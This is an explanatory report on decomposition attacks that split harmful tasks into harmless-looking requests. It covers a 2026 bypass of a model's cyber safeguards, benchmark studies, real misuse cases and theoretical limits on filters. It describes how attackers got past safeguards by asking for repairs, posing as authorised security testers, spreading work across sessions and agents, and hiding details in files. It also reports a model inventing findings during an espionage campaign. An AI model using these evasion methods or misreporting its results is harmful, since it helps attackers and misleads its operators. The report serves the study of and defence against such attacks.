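In June 2026 this ambiguity led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model. Since April, Anthropic had limited its most capable models to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies because the models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released a new model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for the selected defenders.

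Fable 5's cyber safeguards followed the design of the 2026 classifiers, with a probe on the model's activations followed by a classifier, as SC Media reported. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards as a whole were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Fortune (2026) quoted the company's Dianne Penn as expecting some benign requests to "end up being blocked initially".

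Fable 5's safeguards performed strongly in testing before release. An outside bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

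Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got around the safeguards by asking for defensive help. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling software flaws, read their report at Anthropic's request. She describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the security company she founded. The researchers gave several Claude models open-source programs with known flaws and new code with planted flaws, and asked them to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it helped when the researchers asked for repairs instead. They then turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work, which took several manual steps.

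Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. to demand its removal within 90 minutes, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

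The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. President Trump had approved the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

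According to CyberScoop, the government was concerned that foreign adversaries could do whatever American researchers had done. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models comparable threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

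David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to the Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*. The article also cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion.

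Moussouris thought the order was a serious mistake. In her view, the requests worked because they were defensive, and finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for security. Removing the ability would make the model worse at that work, while attackers could turn to foreign or open-weight models. She and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

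In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific set of code and fix any flaws. The company objected that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases by leading AI companies. Anthropic was later less dismissive of the report's contents and acknowledged that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But in Anthropic's own comparison, three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

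This comparison is good evidence that the particular results gave attackers little uplift. It doesn't fully address the government's worry about what the same method might achieve on harder code. The weaker models' success on easy examples wouldn't be reassuring if a request for repairs led Fable 5 to flaws that no other model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but outsiders had little chance to check. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and the officials who talked to reporters spoke anonymously.

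Whether the Amazon researchers found a jailbreak depends on which task one looks at. The categories Anthropic published in July class repairing a known flaw as benign, finding a flaw that other models can find as low-risk dual use, and writing an exploit as high-risk dual use. The researchers' work involved all three. A model can't repair a flaw without locating it, and a script that checks a repair may work by attempting the attack that the repair should stop. So when a filter allows a request for a repair, the answer can contain much of what the filter blocked a moment earlier.

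The episode resembles a decomposition attack in that people combined permitted help with their own work. But it does not meet one of the four conditions that Sun and colleagues set, because an attacker could have managed without Fable 5. Weaker models gave the same results.

### What the new classifier cost

The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique but also wrongly flagged more routine coding and debugging requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

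Anthropic's account gave no figure for the additional false positives, so nobody outside the company can work out how many legitimate requests were blocked for each harmful one. Anthropic itself considered the newly blocked behaviour routine defensive work, which suggests that most of the people affected were legitimate users.

Moussouris had predicted this result. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. Affected users still received help, but from the weaker Opus 4.8. She argued that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5 and that those most in need of AI's help would be left more exposed. She wanted to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders or add heavily to computing costs.

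Her argument is strongest for flaws that many models can find, since blocking one model then protects almost nobody. It is weaker for flaws that only the most capable model can find. If attackers cannot find such a flaw any other way, a delay may give the software's maintainers time to repair it first, provided that some defenders have access to the stronger model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 selectively to try to provide that head start.

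### How later safeguards moved the line

Anthropic had promised to narrow its safeguards over time. Biology was the easiest place to start because, at launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut these handovers by about 85% in testing. The company expected the biggest difference on everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results or understand symptoms.

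In September, Anthropic changed its computer security rules with Fable 5.1, which lets every user search source code for flaws, as Opus 5 already did. The change came less than three months after the government's order and permitted the kind of security review that Fable 5 had refused in Amazon's test. Fable 5.1 still blocks other risky dual-use work. Because it is better at such work than Fable 5, Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin, and its safeguards activate more often than those on Opus 5.

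Some users would see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The reduction helps such users, but it is a poor measure of the filter's accuracy because a company can reduce interventions by training a better classifier or by allowing something it used to block, and Anthropic did both.

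For work that Fable 5.1 still blocks, Anthropic relies on information that the request can't supply. Life scientists can apply to a verification programme for access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned a similar programme for security professionals. OpenAI's access programme for approved defenders uses the same approach. Anthropic also built Mythos 5.1 into Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Every business on the Enterprise plan can use it, so they get the stronger model's help with a defensive task without direct access to the model. Smaller organisations without the plan still depend on what Fable 5.1's classifiers let through.

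## What the experiments and known misuse cases show

Since 2024, researchers have tested decomposition attacks on real models, and AI companies have described users who split up harmful work. Researchers can fairly easily check whether a guarded model will help with the parts of a task that it refuses as a whole, but it is harder to check whether that help lets anyone do something they couldn't have done anyway. Several headline figures are weaker evidence of this than they look.

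### Pairs of models in 2024

Jones and colleagues studied attackers with access to several models. Their code test had 300 examples, each pairing a programming exercise with a security flaw that an attacker might want in the program. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4 judged that the program worked and contained the flaw.

Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored zero alone because it nearly always refused. The table shows how five weaker open-weight models scored alone and when paired with Opus, which did the difficult but harmless part of the work.

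| Weaker model | Alone | Alone, with the task split | Paired with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

The most striking result is Llama 2 70B's increase from about 3% alone to 43% with help. But Mistral 7B and Mixtral each reached about 25% alone, and an attacker would presumably have started with one of those. The best pair beat the best weak model alone by about 24 percentage points, a large gain but much smaller than Llama 2 70B's 40-point increase.

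The team also found that success tended to rise as either model improved. Four of the five weaker models did best with Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models tested. But the gain from a stronger guarded model was small. Llama 2 70B scored 39.0% with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest, and 42.7% with Opus, each give or take nearly three points. The choice of weaker model made far more difference, although Llama 2 7B did better than the larger 13B version.

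Claude 3 Opus wrote the exercises and flaws, and no security professional checked the finished programs. Jones and colleagues accepted this to keep costs down, and argue that errors by the judge are unlikely to explain such large jumps. All of these models are now long out of date.

### Fifty hard questions about biology

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tried to measure uplift more directly but found existing tests unsuitable. Two Claude models refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so the test couldn't show whether an attack had beaten a safeguard. Models did refuse the questions in some other tests, but those questions were so easy that weak models could answer most of them once a simple jailbreak had removed the refusals.

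The team wanted questions that a well-guarded model would refuse, a capable model could answer and a weak model could not. They generated 4,800 candidates and filtered them in three steps:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more dangerous | 4,800 |
| GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all gave the same answer | 4,042 |
| Safety-trained Claude models refused | 1,227 |
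| Two weak models answered wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The last step removed about 96% of the remaining questions, which suggests that weak models could already answer much of what guarded models refuse. The surviving questions seem to measure real knowledge. Across ten models, scores on them closely tracked general ability in biology (a rank correlation of 0.94, against 0.11 for WMDP's own biology questions). However, the answer key is only what three models agreed on. They could share a mistake, and one of them had written the questions.

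In the decomposition attack, a small open-weight model wrote sub-questions, sent them to the guarded model and worked out a final answer from the replies. In a second version, the team first trained the small model to write better sub-questions. They compared both versions with four conventional jailbreaks, and for each model the table gives the score of the best-scoring one of the four.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best conventional jailbreak | Decomposition | Decomposition, trained version |
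|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

GPT-5 is the clearest case for decomposition, but the 1.3% it scored when asked WMDP's questions directly is too low a baseline. Refusals counted as wrong answers, and an attacker who met a refusal could guess instead. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%, which is a fairer baseline. If an attacker knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 45.3% would mean knowing about 27% of the answers.

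Guessing also favors the decomposition attack in the comparison with conventional jailbreaks. Its small model always gave a final answer and so benefited from lucky guesses, while a conventional jailbreak scored nothing when the target model refused. The best conventional jailbreak scored 18.7% against GPT-5. If all of its failures had been refusals and the attacker had guessed after each one, it would have scored about 39%, which is still behind decomposition but by much less.

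A conventional jailbreak scored higher than decomposition on the two Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, though by less than one point on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The basic version of decomposition beat every conventional jailbreak only on GPT-5, and the trained version also did so on o3 and GPT-4o. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points from the choice of questions alone, so small differences mean little.

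Brown and colleagues argue that decomposition helps most against the safest models. GPT-5 fits that pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused almost everything when asked directly, but a conventional jailbreak worked on it at least as well as decomposition did. Decomposition seems to have its largest advantage on models that developers have already made hard to jailbreak by conventional methods.

The safeguards still had an effect, as GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%. The models evidently treated many of the parts as harmful, so the experiment does not meet the stricter definition, under which a service should allow every part. GPT-5's score of 45.3% also implies a large jailbreak tax, the loss of answer quality that a jailbreak causes, because capable models without refusals had given the same answers to all 50 questions.

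### Agents in a simulated company

Multiple-choice questions test what a model knows, but an agent, a model that can use software tools, can also carry out a harmful act. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, first published June 2026) tests this with a benchmark called DecompBench. Its 253 tasks take place in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and a chat system. The tasks include data theft, sabotage and harassment, but nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

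The researchers first wrote 101 outlines of attacks by hand, each with steps that depend on one another. Software filled in the details, and GPT-4o then divided each finished task into subtasks, six on average. The agent received each subtask in a new conversation with no memory of the previous ones, but its changes to the company's files and databases remained. For about three quarters of the checks on whether an attack had worked, a program inspected the system, for example to see whether a database row had changed. GPT-4o judged the rest at least in part.

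Six of the seven agents tested behaved similarly: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3. The seventh, the smaller open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused much less from the start.

| | Six agents | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the whole task | 88.3–96.4% | 23.8% |
| Refused at least one subtask | 5.5–16.6% | 1.8% |
| Completed the task when it was whole | At most 2.8% | 15.7% |
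| Completed the task when it was split | 42.7–68.3% | 32.0% |

Newer and more capable agents were not always more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini, and Opus 5 completed fewer than Haiku 4.5. After reading the transcripts, the researchers attributed this to overthinking. Most failures on split tasks came from mistakes in using the software, and refusals accounted for at most about a third. The researchers ran the larger models only once, so small differences between those models may be due to chance.

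To check that the subtasks were harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues ran each one on its own through three safety classifiers that had not been used to build the benchmark. On average, the classifiers labelled about 97% of subtasks as harmless. Human labels for 150 subtasks matched the classifiers' labels 95% to 99% of the time.

If 97% of subtasks pass unflagged and the flags fall at random, a task with six subtasks has about a 17% chance of containing at least one flagged subtask (1 − 0.97⁶). A service that blocked every flagged subtask might therefore stop some of these attacks, but it would also wrongly block some ordinary requests.

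A more serious problem is that the software dividing the tasks also hid some harmful details in files, which later subtasks referred to without stating what was in them. The classifiers saw only the text of each subtask, so their results show that the wording looked harmless. They might have flagged the subtasks if they had been able to read the files. The experiment therefore combines decomposition with disguise, and the results don't show how much each contributed. A filter that checked what the agent was about to do might catch many of the disguised steps.

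The benchmark also doesn't show whether an attacker would need a guarded model. As a control, the team gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It completed none, but it is a small model from 2024. GLM-5.3 was among the six agents that completed at least 42.7% of the split tasks, and anyone with enough computing power can run it and try to remove its refusals. An attacker who succeeded might have no reason to split the task.

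### Whether larger models give more useful parts

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more capable guarded model makes decomposition more dangerous. They had one modified open-weight model divide each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral-sounding questions and later combine the answers, and they varied only the model that answered the questions. Four AI judges compared one model's combined answers with another's and chose the set that would help more with the harmful goal.

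Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models' answers won more often. Refusals also affected how models from different companies compared. DeepSeek's chat model refused 11% of the questions outright and did comparatively poorly. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% outright and partially refused another 19%, but its combined results were still competitive with the best. Liao and colleagues conclude that a model can detect a risk, withhold some information and still reveal useful fragments.

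These comparisons show which answer the judges preferred. AI judges may favour a fuller or more confident answer, and no one checked whether the extra detail was correct or would help anyone do harm.

Liao and colleagues also prove a theorem about why size might matter. Imagine an ideal model that answers exactly as its training data would imply. Let *R\** be the chance that its answers to *k* permitted questions combine into a forbidden result, and let *R* be the same chance for the real model. If Δ measures how far the real model's answer to each question differs on average from the ideal model's, then:

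|*R* − *R\**| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2)

Larger models usually have a smaller Δ, so *R* must lie closer to *R\**. If the training data contain the ingredients of a harmful result, *R\** may be high, and *R* may rise toward it as models improve. The theorem doesn't show that risk must rise with size, because *R* could also fall toward *R\**. The bound is also loose. With five questions, it allows any value of *R* once Δ reaches 0.4, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Δ accumulates over every word, so it could easily exceed 0.4 for long answers.

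In a harmless test of the same idea, the team trained small models on facts from 100 how-to articles but left out the instructions themselves. Wider models, which have more parameters, gave the missing instructions a higher probability. This gain was larger than for 100 comparison articles, but the training data included the facts from those articles too, so the comparison can't show that the scattered facts caused the improvement.

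### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented real case of task splitting is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

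The attackers built a system that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system divided each attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude without revealing the overall purpose. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own. The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests per second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

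Besides splitting up the work, the operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to gaining Claude's cooperation. The story alone might have been enough to get Claude's help with much of the work. Anthropic has not published the prompts or tested the two methods separately, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

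The case also doesn't fit the strict definition of a decomposition attack, because some of the tasks, such as trying out stolen login details, are acceptable only with the system owner's consent. A service with the rules Anthropic later set for Fable 5, which block even authorised break-in tests, could refuse such tasks without recognising the whole campaign.

Anthropic could see the requests directly and confirmed some of the break-ins, but it inferred that a government was responsible and that attackers probably use other companies' models in the same way. Anthropic also reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, an obstacle that benchmarks seldom capture.

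### Other reports of split work

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop tools for stealing passwords and other login details. The model refused direct requests for malicious code, so the operator mostly asked for building blocks instead. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups because members of those groups had posted evidence of the work in a Telegram channel.

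This is close to a textbook decomposition attack, since the separate requests followed a refusal. What happened next is less certain, because a company can usually see the requests and answers but has to infer what someone built from them. CyberScoop quoted OpenAI as saying that users in such cases were "likely" putting innocuous answers to malicious use outside its platform.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, based on records its researchers had collected of prompts that criminals and other users had left on computers. It lists splitting work across sessions and files as an effective way around safeguards, but most of the other methods were simpler. Often the user just claimed to own the target or to have permission to test it.

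The clearest example of splitting was Hephaestus, a toolkit that used more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles, none of which had the full objective. Cisco Talos found that its operators had broken into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign of resistance from the models. The operators described tasks in neutral terms, so this case also combined splitting with disguise. Security teams use similar tools for authorised tests.

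Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports further cases, in which four groups used Claude to write software for conventional weapons and split the work across many sessions to hide what they were building. One group, in northern Yemen, was working on guided rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket and returned within hours to ask Claude why the test had apparently failed.

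Anthropic also describes a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses while hiding the final customer. The company points out that requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches look ordinary on their own. But the same person also asked Claude to help write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls, which revealed the purpose of the other requests.

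Another case resembles the model combinations that Jones and colleagues studied. A platform serving life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. Some of the work involved making a virus more dangerous, though Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

Researchers sometimes count a case as decomposition when there is little evidence that the user split the task deliberately. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT several separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He may have been avoiding a refusal, or simply asking about each thing as it came up. They also cite people who used AI to apply for jobs under false identities. A job application has separate parts, such as a cover letter and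 an interview, so it would be normal even for an honest applicant to ask for help with each separately.

The same ambiguity affects cases that involve many agents. In Anthropic's September report, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers used one AI agent to divide the investigation of targets among many others. Honest programmers organise large jobs the same way, because agents work faster in parallel. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users now stand out more for how they coordinate AI systems than for technical skill. This suggests that serious attackers commonly divide their work, but it doesn't show how often they do so to get past a safeguard.

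### From benchmark scores to harm

In the experiments, an attack succeeded if the attacker chose the right option, changed a simulated company's records or produced an answer that AI judges preferred. These successes are closer to real harm in some fields than in others. Someone who answers a biology question correctly still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The cyber tests come closer because altering a database is itself harmful. Even so, DecompBench's agents could already reach most of the systems they attacked, and no security team was trying to stop them.

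The real cases suggest that attackers' own skills and equipment still matter a good deal. Cisco Talos found that skilled users built powerful tools with AI, while unskilled users produced software that worked poorly and struggled to fix it. The weapons developers in Anthropic's report already had hardware and expertise. Anthropic found no evidence that the Yemeni group had deployed a working weapon, although the group had built simulation software that no longer depended on Claude.

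Benchmarks can also understate the danger. The experiments mostly split tasks automatically, and a determined person might do better. When Brown and colleagues trained their small model to write better sub-questions, its score rose on six of the seven guarded models. State-backed groups can spend weeks on one target, whereas the benchmark allowed twelve calls to the guarded model per question.

None of these experiments tested the layered safeguards on Fable 5 or Astra. The results are good evidence that a model's refusal of a whole task is a poor predictor of how it will treat the parts, but weaker evidence about how far an attacker would get against a company's full set of safeguards.

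Known cases can't fill this gap, because companies report only the misuse they detect, and someone who splits a task well is less likely to be detected. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are notable examples, not typical misuse. It found no cases on Fable or Mythos models except one of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. That is mildly encouraging, but the report covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of that time.

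## Whether any filter could catch everything

Testing can't show that a filter will never fail, so some researchers have asked whether a perfect filter, one that blocks every harmful text and allows every harmless one, is mathematically possible. Meeting only the first condition is easy, because a filter can block every harmful text by blocking all text.

There are three main arguments against perfect filters. Each of them proves something, but usually less than the headlines suggest.

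### Undecidable questions about programs

*LLM Censorship*, the 2023 paper by Glukhov and colleagues that introduced mosaic prompts, also argues that recognising harmful text can be an undecidable problem. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

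The argument has three premises:

- Language models read and write programs, including instructions precise enough to count as programs.
- Whether a program is harmful depends on what it does when it runs.
- By a result called Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

It follows that no filter can sort every program correctly into harmful and harmless.

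Suppose the newspaper's crossword bot can also write programs, and the editors want a filter that blocks any program that would delete the puzzle archive. For any harmless program A, someone could write a second program that runs A and then deletes the archive. The second program deletes the archive only if A eventually stops, so a perfect filter would have to block it if A stops and allow it if A runs forever. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so there is no perfect filter. The filter could first run the program in a safe place, but if nothing had happened after a year, the program could still be either harmless or just slow.

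Real computers are finite, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" when inputs and memory have limits. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists only if the rule it enforces is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. But if answers have a maximum length, only finitely many are possible, so a perfect filter could in principle check each answer against a complete list of the forbidden ones.

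Nobody could compile the list by checking every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of exactly 100 tokens. Amer and colleagues also show that, for an undecidable rule, no general method can produce the right filter for every maximum length. Their result doesn't show that a good filter for a particular length must be hard to find or need a lot of computation.

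A company can also choose a rule that is easier to enforce. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, and so is a rule against programs that delete the archive within their first million steps, because the filter can run each program for a million steps and check whether it deletes the archive. But the new rule may not match what the company wanted to prevent.

### What the worst case says about ordinary traffic

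Undecidability implies almost nothing about how often a filter will be wrong in practice, since a filter could misjudge infinitely many texts but rarely receive any of them. Amer and colleagues prove that for any pattern of use and any chosen error rate, however small, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. This holds even for undecidable rules, though again there is no general method for building the filter.

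A similar result in computer security dates from the 1980s, when Fred Cohen showed that no algorithm can identify every computer virus. People still find antivirus software worth running.

Attackers, however, choose which texts to send. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the damage. If a fraction α of uses come from attackers, an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ, then the average loss per use is at least

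α × σ × λ

Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds and each success does $10 million of damage. The average loss is then at least $1 per use, even if the filter never makes a mistake with anyone else. This calculation is the same whether or not the filter's rule is decidable, so judging whether a filter is good enough against attackers requires measuring how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

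Glukhov and colleagues give a second proof that does cover answers of limited length. It builds on their point that encoding a forbidden text doesn't make it permissible. Suppose the model can apply any code a user describes, and the filter checks only the answer, with no information about which codes the user knows. Any answer might then be a forbidden text in code, so a filter that had to rule this out would have to block every answer.

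The proof's weak point is its assumption that the filter sees only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues say the proof would not apply to methods that also consider the user's input. Anthropic's exchange classifiers do this. Their assumption about the model has become more plausible since 2023, when models still made many mistakes in this kind of work.

### Measuring what an adversary learns

Even a filter that judged every text correctly might not stop a user from learning something forbidden. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a "security adversary", who tries to make the model produce a forbidden text, from an "inferential adversary", who tries to learn something forbidden and will use any answers that help. The colleague who subtracted two payroll totals to find Maria's salary was an inferential adversary.

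The argument starts from the premise that the danger lies in what a person ends up knowing. If so, a guarantee of safety has to limit what anyone can infer from all the model's answers together. The company can't tell who will combine the answers, so it has to apply the limit to everyone. The guarantee will therefore make the model less useful to honest users, who often need the same facts as adversaries.

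To make this precise, Glukhov and colleagues measure how much an adversary's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question changes. If the adversary gives the correct answer a probability *p* before talking to the model and *q* afterwards, the leakage is

*q* × log(*q*/*p*)

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the correct answer now seems to the adversary. Multiplying by *q* gives more weight to changes that leave the adversary confident. Without *q*, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count the same as a rise from 10% to 90%, though only the second would give the adversary an answer worth acting on.

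Suppose eight words would fit a prize clue, and a reader considers them equally likely. The bot won't give the answer, but it will give small hints, such as whether the word contains an E. Each hint rules out half the remaining words. With logarithms to base 2, the leakage in bits is:

| Hints received | Words left | Belief in the right word | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1/8 | 0 |
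| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each of these hints leaks only 0.25 bits by itself, which adds up to 0.75 bits for all three. But seen together, the three hints leak 3 bits and reveal the word. A filter that allowed any hint leaking less than half a bit by itself would allow all of them.

### The price of a guarantee

Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε on average, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε on average, plus an extra term if the answers depend on each other in certain ways. They also describe a defence that meets the limit of ε per answer by giving blank replies at random. If the most revealing answer would leak *L* on average, the system gives a real reply with probability ε/*L*.

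This proof requires averaging over every hint the reader might have expected beforehand, including those that would have ruled out the right word. The reader expects a hint to keep the right word half the time, so the average leak from one hint is half of 0.25, or 0.125 bits. Three hints all keep it one time in eight, so their average leak is an eighth of 3, or 0.375 bits. This is exactly three times 0.125, which is within the limit.

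To limit the average leak from three hints to 0.125 bits, the editors could have the bot answer each request with probability one third. To keep the same limit over thirty hints, the bot could answer only one request in thirty. Honest readers would be refused just as often, so reducing the leak also makes the bot less useful.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. The bot's hints are true, so they never rule out the right word. Without the random blanks, three hints would reveal it every time, even though the average leak is only 0.375 bits. A secret can therefore be fully disclosed even when the average leak is low, and a company that relied on the average could be badly misled.

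A second theorem covers every defence that meets the limit, including ones that don't use random blanks. Roughly, under any such defence, an answer can be very useful to an honest user only if the question is sufficiently unrelated to the forbidden ones, or if the answer would make an adversary more confident of something harmless. A reader who asks how the wordplay in this week's prize clue works could therefore get an answer stripped of nearly all its usefulness, though one who asks about last year's puzzle may lose nothing.

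The main objection is that no company could calculate the leakage. It would need a list of forbidden questions with their correct answers, and it would have to consider every adversary's prior beliefs and every set of requests they might send. This is possible with eight words but hardly with a chemist's partial knowledge. The theorem shows that a guarantee involves a trade-off, but not how large that trade-off is for a real service. The measure also covers only what an adversary believes, not their ability to act on it.

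The random defence also ignores the user's history. A system that tracked earlier hints could give the first one freely and refuse the third, which would affect most honest readers much less.

Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage using multiple-choice questions, which let them read a small model's belief in each option directly. The small model sent about six sub-questions to Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model with filters on its inputs and outputs. With Llama 3.1 8B as the small model, splitting the questions leaked an average of 0.59 in biology and 0.38 in chemistry, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for PAIR, an automated conventional jailbreak. Splitting also leaked more than PAIR with a second small model, from Mistral, but the difference in chemistry could easily have been chance. The test had only 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions, and all the models are now old, but it shows that leakage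 can be measured when the forbidden question and its answer are known.

*Bits Leaked per Query*, a NeurIPS paper, uses a related measure to show that an attacker who wants an error rate of *e* needs at least log(1/*e*)/*I* queries, where *I* is the information each query reveals about the attacker's target. For an error rate of 1%, the minimum is about 66 queries at 0.1 bits each and about 664 at 0.01 bits. Cutting the leakage to a tenth therefore multiplies the minimum number of queries by ten but doesn't make the attack impossible.

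### Filters with much less computing power than the model

The third argument comes from cryptography. Companies want filters to be fast and cheap, so a filter usually does much less computation than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this gap can make perfect filtering impossible.

Their main theorem states that, for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make the model give harmful answers and that no filter running much faster than the model can reliably tell from the innocent ones. A filter that fast would have to let the adversarial prompts through or block innocent ones too.

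The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The filter does far less computation than the model. In the formal version, the model can do a calculation of *t* steps, and the filter must take far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and *t* were a million, this would mean far fewer than a thousand steps.
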